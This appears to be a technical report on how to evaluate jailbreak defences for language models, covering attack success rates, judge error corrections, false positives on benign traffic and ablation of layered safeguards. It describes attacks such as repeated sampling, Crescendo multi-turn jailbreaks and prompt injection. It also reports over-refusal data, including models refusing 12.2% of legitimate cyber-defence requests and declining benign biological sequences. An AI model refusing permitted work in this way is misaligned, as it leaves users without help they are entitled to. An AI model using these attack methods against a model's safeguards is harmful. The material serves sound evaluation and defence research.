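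Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One attack varied the model's sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. It drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to choose the one to judge. Its ASR was 0.89. The rival attack optimised a prompt over 500 steps but drew only one response to judge, and its ASR was 0.31. The gap may be due more to the first attack having 392 chances instead of one than to the attacks themselves. A fairer test would have judged responses to 392 of the prompts that the rival produced during optimisation.

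Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main setting for randomness). The ASR for at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance to many that otherwise had virtually no chance, and over 49 attempts those small chances produced successes.

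Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much of a jailbreak's reported success plain repetition could match. An earlier evaluation of 17 attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat had reported a success rate of 0.88 for the best attack, with about 50 attempts per goal, and below 0.6 for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the 0.88 and 0.83 are only roughly comparable.

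Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its results don't show how often a current model complies with harmful requests, but the argument about repetition applies to any model whose answers vary. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, sampling 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified requests. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase. The classifier released by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used, counted 80% of requests as successes. A language model with a stricter rubric counted 50%, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. If the classifier erred as much in the earlier rerun, a large part of the 0.83 was judge error, especially since a temperature of 2.0 tends to produce more incoherent text.

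Nguyen and colleagues recommend a matched baseline. If an attack gets five responses per goal, the evaluator should also send the unmodified request five times, and the difference between the two success rates is what the attack adds. In their own tests on Vicuna, the ranking of two attacks reversed when the response limits changed. The first attack had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, while the second had 32% with a single response. When both could collect at most five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

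### Harmless goals in harmful sets

That earlier evaluation, by Chu and colleagues, used 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded on the first attempt, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one in the adult-content category that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

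The ten requests on political activities were compared in detail with the OpenAI policy that had probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly would not have in two, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, and a model can say yes without writing any.

Harmless goals raise the ASR of a system that is behaving properly. Suppose 20% of the goals are harmless, the model answers all of those, and attacks succeed on 2% of the rest. The measured ASR is

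0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 2% = 21.6%

Adding an input classifier that blocks half of the harmless requests and none of the successful attacks would cut the measured ASR by nearly half, to 11.6%. The classifier would only have added false positives, but these would count as a gain in safety. An ablation on such a set will favour whichever layer blocks most indiscriminately.

A high success rate for unmodified requests is a useful warning, and an evaluator can read the requests that the bare model answers before testing any defence. Repeated requests are harder to notice. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-goal subset of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. Earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates from the subset, but three of its requests are still about hacking government databases. A model that complies with one will probably comply with the others, so the 50 goals provide less evidence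 than 50 unrelated ones would.

### Partial and degraded answers

People who read the same answer can disagree about whether an attack succeeded because they define success differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) graded answers from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance. They counted answers at level 3 or above as harmful, where level 3 is partial compliance, with some relevant information but serious gaps or caveats. They also graded willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as a success.

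StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, takes another approach. A refusal scores zero. For any other answer, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and the method converts the ratings to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

This filters out vague answers, but a detailed and confident answer can score well and still be wrong. Whether that matters depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a dangerous activity may have to be correct to be useful, whereas a harassing message is harmful in itself. A test of biological misuse therefore needs a judge who can tell whether the instructions would work.

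The definition of success is particularly important for layered systems, because several layers degrade answers without preventing them. An exchange classifier may stop a response halfway, and a fallback to a weaker model may produce a poorer one. Suppose an output layer turns ten complete answers out of 100 into partial ones. This cuts the ASR by ten percentage points if only complete answers count as successes, but leaves it unchanged if partial answers also count. Reporting how many answers fall at each level would let readers apply either definition.

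### How well judges match people

Few evaluators have the resources to have people read every response, so most rely on automated judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these judges with human labels on two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 requests and responses from four older models under five attacks. Three annotators labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It leaves out refusals, so it concentrates on harder cases. People labelled 73 of its responses as successful.

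Five of the six judging methods need a general-purpose language model. Mu used the same model for all five, a version of Qwen modified so it would not refuse to read harmful text, so differences between their results come from the methods themselves. The sixth method, HarmBench, uses its own trained classifier.

JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on JailbreakQR. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. On JailMeter-Eva, JADES had an accuracy of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 3.9%. Accuracy is a weak measure on that set, because a judge that called every response a failure would score 78%. JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate there, but more than a third of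 the successes it reported were false.

JADES leads StrongREJECT on JailbreakQR by about 11 responses out of 400. The same researchers built JADES and JailbreakQR, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success, although JADES also won on the competitor's dataset. Both datasets are in English and contain answers from models that are now old. The human annotators' agreement on JailbreakQR was 0.823, where 1 is complete agreement, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be cases on which people would also disagree.

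The accuracy of a prompted judge depends on the model behind it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three small open models with a short prompt on 596 human-labelled responses. The models identified only 6% to 65% of the successful attacks. HarmBench's classifier identified 97.4%, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were failed attacks. Because the small models missed so many successes, using them as tested would make almost any defence look strong. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have helped these models.

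Schwinn and colleagues found automated judges much less reliable than Mu did. They collected 6,642 responses to attacks that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. This does not contradict Mu's figures of around 90%, because responses that one judge has already misclassified are unusually hard to judge. But these responses decide the result of an any-of-N test, which counts a goal as a success if even one response is flagged. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, since they often made the same mistakes.

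### Judge error at low success rates

A judge correctly flags some share of the real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the failures, its own false positive rate. This judge FPR has nothing to do with how often the defences block benign users. Flags come from both groups, so for one response per goal:

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + judge FPR × (1 − true ASR)

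Mu's figures for JADES on JailbreakQR imply a TPR of about 90%. Suppose a judge with that TPR and a 5.8% FPR assesses a well-defended system whose true ASR is 2%:

0.90 × 2% + 0.058 × 98% = 1.8% + 5.7% = 7.5%

The measured rate is almost four times the true one, and about three quarters of the reported successes are actually failed attacks. If a new layer cut the true ASR from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 7.5% to 6.6%. Even if the system stopped every attack, the measured rate would still be 5.8%.

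At high success rates the bias reverses, because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts. This judge's two errors cancel out at a true ASR of about 37%. Systems look weaker than they are below that rate and stronger above it, so the measured difference between a good defence and a bad one is too small.

Repeated attempts make a judge much more likely to wrongly report success on a goal. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of only 1%, given 50 failed responses per goal, would report success on 39.5% of goals if its errors were independent. At an FPR of 5.8%, the figure would be 95%. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect in practice with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once they had corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged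 responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Correcting for the judge

If the TPR and the judge FPR are known, an evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

true ASR = (measured ASR − judge FPR) / (TPR − judge FPR)

In the example, this gives (7.5% − 5.8%) / (90% − 5.8%), or 2%. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when the two rates in the denominator are equal, because the test then carries no information.

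For judges that flag too much, Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct). This works only if the precision comes from responses with a similar success rate. On JailbreakQR, where slightly more than half of the responses were successes, the precision of JADES works out to about 95%. At a true ASR of 2%, its precision is only about 24%, so multiplying the measured 7.5% by 95% gives 7.1%, which is still far too high.

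The Rogan–Gladen correction needs good estimates of the judge's error rates, and these have to come from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both the test and the labelled sample. When the test is very large and the true ASR is low, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge FPR. With m labelled failures, the 95% margin is then roughly

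1.96 × (1 − true ASR) × √(judge FPR × (1 − judge FPR) / m) / (TPR − judge FPR)

For the judge in the example, 200 labelled failures give a margin of 3.8 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a true ASR of 2% from zero. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,800 labelled failures.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

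Using one set of error rates to correct both results can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 38 percentage points for one model's answers but by only 9 for the other's. Correcting both models' biology results with the same error rates ranked the wrong model as better, with high statistical confidence. The same could happen in an ablation, since adding a layer can change the style and length of the answers as well as their number. An evaluator should therefore label a sample from each configuration.

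When successes are rare, it may be easier to have people check the responses the judge flags. In a test of 1,000 responses with a true ASR of 2%, the example judge flags about 75, of which 18 are real successes. A reviewer can read those 75, remove the false positives, and divide the remaining 18 by the judge's TPR of 90% to get an estimate of 20 successes. If the TPR were really 80%, the estimate should have been 22 or 23, but that error is far smaller than the one from leaving in the 57 false positives.

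## Measuring false positives on benign conversations

A false positive rate means little without its unit. Suppose a system wrongly blocks 0.05% of benign exchanges, where an exchange is one user message and the reply. If the errors are independent, the chance that a conversation of 20 exchanges contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^20 ≈ 1%

Someone who has ten such conversations in a month has a 9.5% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. All three figures describe the same system at the same threshold.

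In practice, errors cluster, which lowers the rate per conversation. Fifty thousand conversations of 20 exchanges contain a million exchanges, so this system makes about 500 wrong blocks. If the blocks were scattered at random, they would affect about 498 conversations. If each affected conversation had five, because conversations usually stay on one topic, such as pesticides, they would affect 100 conversations, or 0.2%. Fewer people would encounter an error, but those who did might find the service useless. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found similar clustering among requests from a cyber-defence competition. Among the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, models had also refused 32.7%, compared with 12.3% among the ten most similar to an answered prompt.

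A false positive rate averaged over all conversations can hide a much higher rate in long ones, because most conversations are very short. In *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million chatbot conversations, 59% consisted of a single exchange and only 3.7% went beyond ten. Evaluators should report the rate per message, per conversation and per user over a stated period, along with the lengths of the conversations.

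Evaluations should also break down the false positive rate by topic. An overall rate of 0.05% could mean 0.01% for almost everyone and 4% for the one user in a hundred who works in microbiology. Two defences with the same refusal rate on general traffic can still differ on particular topics. Cunningham and colleagues set their activation probe and their separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

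### Kinds of benign data

XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They are good for detecting defences that react to alarming words, but the older sets have become too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public sets. The models refused between one and seven of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). They differed more on newer sets, refusing 6.2% to 32.8% of prompts in the hard version of OR-Bench and 15.2% to 45.2% in FalseReject.

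Those percentages cover only refusals that the models wrote. Jordan also recorded when a provider's classifier blocked a prompt. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for about three quarters of the total. On XSTest, the classifier blocked three prompts and the model refused one. Counting only written refusals can therefore miss most of a layered system's false positives.

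Some refusals on the harder sets may be defensible. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model had sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model then answered every time in 263 of them. The models had apparently refused because of what the answer would enable someone to do, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such requests are benign. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) deals with doubtful labels by using 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts.

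Synthetic conversations are easy to produce and can be matched closely to attacks. For *SafeDream* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a benign conversation for each attack, on the same topic and with a similar number of turns, so that a detector could not use topic or length to tell them apart. But the researchers regenerated any conversation flagged by at least one of three safety classifiers, which removed the benign conversations most likely to cause false positives. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a better use of synthetic data, supplementing real logs with harmless conversations that grow more complex or change topic in the way attacks do.

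Public logs contain things that the writers of a synthetic set would not think to include. WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the release of their conversations. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users chose to share. WildChat covers 68 languages, and only 53% of its turns are in English, compared with 92% in ShareGPT. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, so the same defence will probably look much better on ShareGPT. Neither log is a substitute for a particular company's traffic. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62% were requests for help with writing and 7% were about coding, a mixture that few business products would have.

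Developers can use shadow deployment to measure the refusal rate on their own traffic, which has the right mixture of users and topics. Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% of queries this way. Outsiders cannot check such figures, and the traffic is not labelled as benign or harmful.

Even well-chosen benign traffic may include too few specialists to show how a defence affects their work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models were asked to screen biological sequences for toxins. Of 100 benign sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37 and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The test's false positive rate excluded these refusals because it covered only the sequences each model screened.

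### When a threshold meets real conversations

A detection threshold that works on synthetic conversations can be useless on real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) showed this with GradSafe, a detector that uses the protected model's gradients. A gradient describes how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make a particular output more likely. GradSafe pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for a small set of parameters. It scores the prompt higher the more closely the gradient's direction matches the average for known unsafe prompts.

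GradSafe is a detector designed for single prompts. To apply it to conversations, Sheta and colleagues moved a window over the user's messages, scored the text in each position and took the highest score. A window of three covers the current message and the two before it. They also tried scoring all the user's messages together. Both versions ignore the model's replies.

The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. One benign set had 183 conversations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects such as cooking and travel. The other had 2,000 WildChat conversations, sampled to match the attacks' lengths. In the main tests, the protected model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

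With a window of three, the detector's AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against WildChat. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) At the threshold that best balanced precision and detection on the synthetic data, the detector flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations but 90.9% of the WildChat conversations.

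Differences in length may explain part of this. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two user messages, and a longer conversation has more windows, any one of which can produce a high score. But the number of windows cannot be the whole explanation, because the false positive rate also rose, from 15.3% to 90.7%, for the version that scores all the messages together and so has only one chance to flag each conversation. The WildChat sample also contained some real jailbreak attempts, which Sheta and colleagues kept because a deployed detector would receive them too.

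The best window size, and whether the detector worked at all, depended on the attack and the model. These are the AUCs against the same WildChat conversations:

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

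On Llama, shorter windows did better against the human attacks, even in conversations with seven or more user messages. With thresholds reset to flag 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught 51% of attacks when it scored messages one at a time and 32% when it scored them all together. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless text dilutes the signal from the few messages that reveal the attacker's aim. But on Qwen, scoring all the messages together worked best, so this explanation does not hold for every model. With the threshold from Llama's synthetic test, the detector on Qwen flagged between 39% and 83% of WildChat conversations, depending on the window.

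Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually narrows them. Sheta and colleagues ran it on 200 harmful goals and analysed the 149 conversations that succeeded. The detector's AUC was 0.31, which means that these attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful material appeared in the replies, which were not part of the detector's input. Three attempts to repair the detector, including one that built its reference direction from multi-turn attacks, made it slightly worse.

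This was a research detector on two small models, so the 90.9% figure can't be used to estimate the rate of a commercial service. Other detectors have the same problem with thresholds, usually in a milder form. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a perplexity filter, on four open models. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On WildChat, a log of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations. On ToxicChat, another log of real prompts, the MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

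Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but it also cut MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2, over 12 types of attack, from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the higher detection rate had come from a threshold that would have blocked about a fifth of real users' prompts. Thresholds set on either of the two real logs transferred to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though imperfectly.

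In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), researchers set thresholds to catch 90% of synthetic multi-turn attacks, then tested two versions of their detector on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. One version flagged 80% of the conversations and the other flagged all of them. For the second version, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut the flags from 100% to zero, and the detector still caught every synthetic attack in the test. However, the researchers chose the new threshold using the same 1,000 conversations on which they measured the improvement. Because the benign scores all lie in such a narrow band, a slight change in traffic could bring the flags back.

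### Attacks in the benign logs

Real logs contain real attacks, so a classifier tested on them will be right to block some conversations. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts and found 9,845 uses, almost 0.4% of all turns in the released data. A general-purpose classifier that refused 0.1% of WildChat could therefore be blocking only jailbreak attempts. A few users can also have a large influence on the results, as 211 people accounted for 3,903 uses of one prompt.

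Removing every suspicious query from a benign set can make a detector's false positive rate look too low. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) built its benign set from chatbot logs by dropping every query already flagged as toxic, which left requests such as one for a funny love poem in the style of a caveman. A detector with few false positives on that set might still block many legitimate requests from nurses and novelists. Tehabsim and colleagues removed only WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak. The false positive rates hardly changed, so obvious attacks did not explain why the thresholds had failed.

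Automated labels are a poor substitute for reading the conversations. Two moderation tools flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of WildChat's user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so filtering with either tool alone would have missed many toxic messages. Labels can also mark benign prompts as attacks. In an example from *JavelinGuard* (2025), a public test set lists a prompt about translating a historical novel for a class assignment as a jailbreak, apparently because the prompt also asks the model to override earlier requests.

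Whether a message counts as benign depends on what the layer is supposed to stop. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged as toxic were sexual. Nearly all of those flagged messages are benign for a classifier that guards against biological weapons, so blocking them would be a false positive.

Reviewers can estimate the FPR on a large log by labelling only the flagged conversations, because attacks are rare enough to have little effect on the denominator. Suppose the defences flag 60 of 10,000 conversations, and reviewers decide that 25 of the 60 are attacks. The FPR is then 35 out of roughly 9,975, or 0.35%. If the defences had also missed 100 attacks, the FPR would still round to 0.35%. The evaluator should mix in some unflagged conversations so that reviewers do not assume every conversation is suspect. Reviewers should work from a policy written before the test,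 and they need a category for unclear cases. If ten of the 35 were unclear, the evaluator could report a range of 0.25% to 0.35%.

### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Defenders of computer systems have to discuss attacks, which makes their work a hard test for any safeguard. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI analysed 2,390 single-turn requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. They treated every request as legitimate because it came from the competition. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

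Refusal rates varied widely by task. They were 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a system's settings to make it more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and zero for log analysis. The categories are rough because the researchers sorted the requests by keyword. Some refusals were also not obviously mistakes. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Although the student had a legitimate reason, a developer might deliberately have a model refuse such requests as part of a safety margin.

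Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 attack-like words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they did not pair the requests, and someone who writes "exploit" may well be asking for something more sensitive. The words also explain fewer of the refusals than the difference in rates suggests. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained one, and that models refused about 37 of these, out of 291 refusals in total.

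Refusals appeared to depend more on a prompt's meaning than on individual words. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for one that used only the attack-like words and any claims of authorisation. Those claims, such as being on the defending team, seemed to make refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests containing them and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had the requests containing them rewritten without the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

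The paper's 12.2% also combines several kinds of failure, counting deflections and vague answers as well as flat refusals. In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) instead calls it the rate of outright refusal and adds that degraded answers would raise it further.

The researchers found these responses by matching phrases, then had three people label 200 of them. The phrase matching counted 100 as refusals and the people counted 70, with agreement on 160. It follows that 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals, while five of the 100 unflagged ones were. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But unflagged responses made up half of that sample and 87.8% of the full data, so the missed refusals count for much more there:

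0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8% = 12.3%

If the sample represents each group fairly, the two errors almost cancel. Because the correction is based on only five missed refusals, the true rate could be between about 10% and 18%.

### How many conversations a test needs

Most benign test sets are too small to measure the false positive rates that developers aim for. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent conversations is (1 − f)^n. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Luo and Han found no flags in 250 prompts for two undefended models, which rules out only rates above about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes 3/0.0005 = 6,000 conversations with no flags.

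Even a very good system may fail that test. If its true rate is 0.01%, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 6,000 conversations without a flag. To support the same claim, an evaluator needs about 9,500 conversations when allowing for one flag and about 12,600 when allowing for two. The evaluator should fix the number of conversations in advance, since adding more until the result looks good makes the claim too easy to reach.

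When there are some flags, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For an observed rate p in n conversations, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), can give a negative lower limit when errors are rare. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) provides an example in which Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts, GradSafe rejected three and another detector, JBShield, rejected one. The Wilson intervals are 1.3% to 2.6% for Llama Guard, 0.06% to 0.49% for GradSafe and 0.01% to 0.31% for JBShield. Llama Guard clearly rejected more than the others, but the difference between GradSafe and JBShield could be due to chance.

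These intervals apply only to prompts like the ones tested. GradSafe's upper limit of 0.49% comes from curated prompts, while the version Sheta and colleagues adapted flagged 90.9% of real conversations. The two tests used different thresholds and scored different kinds of input, differences that confidence intervals don't account for.

Comparing two low false positive rates takes even more data. An evaluator needs about 47,000 conversations per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.05% and 0.1%, if each system is tested on a separate sample. Setting a threshold also requires a large sample. With 200 calibration prompts, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the two highest scores, and an evaluator cannot set one for a 0.1% rate with any confidence.

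The calculations also assume independent conversations. If the 6,000 conversations come from 600 users with ten each, and errors on the same user's conversations have a correlation of 0.3, the sample carries about as much information as 6,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or roughly 1,600, independent conversations. Sampling one conversation per user avoids the problem.

### Blocks and worse answers

A layer can leave users worse off without blocking anything, for instance by rewriting a prompt in a way that makes the model needlessly cautious. Graders therefore need more than two categories. OR-Bench's grader separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), people scored replies in 20-prompt conversations as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, which shows whether a model becomes less helpful during a conversation.

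Searching for refusal phrases is too crude a way to measure false positives. In Jordan's tests, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but two language-model judges agreed that only 20.9% of responses were refusals. The search overcounted because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model declines in more conversational language.

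An evaluator can measure lost quality by running the same benign prompts with and without a layer and having graders compare the answers without knowing which is which. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the layer blocks ten, makes 60 answers worse and makes 20 better. Some of those changes are due to chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run, and comparing two undefended runs shows how many to expect. The evaluator can then report 1% blocked and a net 4% worse as separate figures, because a combined 5% would treat a lost answer and a slightly vaguer one as the same harm.

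The harm done by a wrongful refusal also depends on whether the user can get past it honestly. Jordan sent each model the benign prompts it had refused, repeating each prompt four times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals, although these shares rise considerably under looser rules for replies on which the judges disagreed. Asking again is therefore an unreliable remedy. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a test of a more natural remedy, in which users explain their harmless purpose over several turns, and compares it with conversations in which they only rephrase or push back. The same method could measure a layered system's recovery rate, defined as the share of wrongly refused users who get a useful answer within, say, three more messages.

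## How to design an ablation of several layers

Once an evaluator can count successful attacks and wrongly blocked conversations, they can switch layers on and off. They first state the threat model and the claim, list the layers, and choose the configurations to test. They then fix the goals, query budget, judge and benign set, and set the thresholds on separate data before running the attacks and analysing the results. These choices can make the same layer look essential or nearly worthless.

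Take an invented system with an input classifier (A), an output classifier (B) and a conversation monitor that can stop a conversation before the answer goes out (C). An evaluator attacks 200 harmful goals under every combination of layers, with these results:

| Layers switched on | ASR | Successful goals out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 120 |
| A | 20% | 40 |
| B | 24% | 48 |
| C | 50% | 100 |
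| A and B | 12% | 24 |
| A and C | 18% | 36 |
| B and C | 20% | 40 |
| A, B and C | 11% | 22 |

A model with no added layers still has its refusal training, which is part of its weights and can't simply be switched off. Measuring its effect requires a version of the model trained without it, which outsiders rarely have. Most ablations therefore start from the refusal-trained model.

### Threat model and claim

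Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. The statement that adding C to A and B reduced the successes from 24 to 22 is descriptive. The claim that C reduces attack success in general is inferential, because it covers goals and attacks outside the test. The claim that C is worth keeping is evaluative, and it also depends on how many legitimate users C blocks and what it costs to run. To support an evaluative claim, an evaluator has to plan the benign tests along with the attacks.

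The threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can do, and how many attempts are allowed. It also determines which layers get a fair test. If all 200 attacks in the example are single messages, C's small contribution may reflect the choice of attacks more than the quality of the monitor.

This is also the time to write down predictions, because a result that matches a specific prediction is much harder to explain away than a pattern noticed afterwards. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open models. Before inspecting any results, they identified the assumption each defence relied on and worked out what the data should look like if that assumption failed. For one defence with adjustable strength, they predicted that a failed assumption would leave the ASR the same at every setting, and it was 13.16% at all three settings they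 tried.

Alotaibi and Ahmed registered their hypotheses and the main pairs of layers before their first run, and then listed where they departed from the plan. They added one pair because a planned pair proved impossible to measure, and they broadened one of their claims about refusals. Such changes are normal, and reporting them lets readers treat the affected results more cautiously.

### Listing the layers

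The list of layers should come from the running system, because its documentation may be incomplete. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens the requests AI agents send to outside tools. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, but ablating it raises the same problems as ablating a jailbreak defence. The documentation describes four tiers, but logs from 25,000 prompts also showed a memory of 118 stored patterns that blocked 2,132 prompts outright, and a later step that blocked requests the earlier tiers had allowed. An ablation of only the four documented tiers would have missed much of what was stopping attacks.

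The list should also record the order of the layers, what each one reads, and whether it can block, escalate or rewrite. Order can matter a lot for layers that rewrite. When Luo and Han applied the same two input modifications in both orders, one order reduced the ASR by an average of 30.5% and the other by 21.9%.

### What switching a layer off means

If a layer can only block, switching it off is simple, because everything it would have blocked goes on to the next layer. In a cascade, the evaluator also has to decide what happens to items that an earlier check sent to the missing layer. If Anthropic removed the second check from its cascade, it could block everything that the first check, a probe, had escalated, or block none of it, but neither result would show how accurate the second check is.

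Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured how much an ablation's result depends on what happens to the prompts that the disabled layer would have judged. In their test of BARBICAN, 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts reached the arbitrator tier, a classifier that judges borderline prompts. When they switched the arbitrator off and let those prompts continue as allowed, 674 of the system's final decisions changed. When they left the prompts unresolved, so that the system's cautious default blocked most of them, 135 decisions changed. When they used the gateway's own fallback for a missing arbitrator, 12 changed. The arbitrator's apparent contribution therefore varied by a factor of 56 across the three methods.

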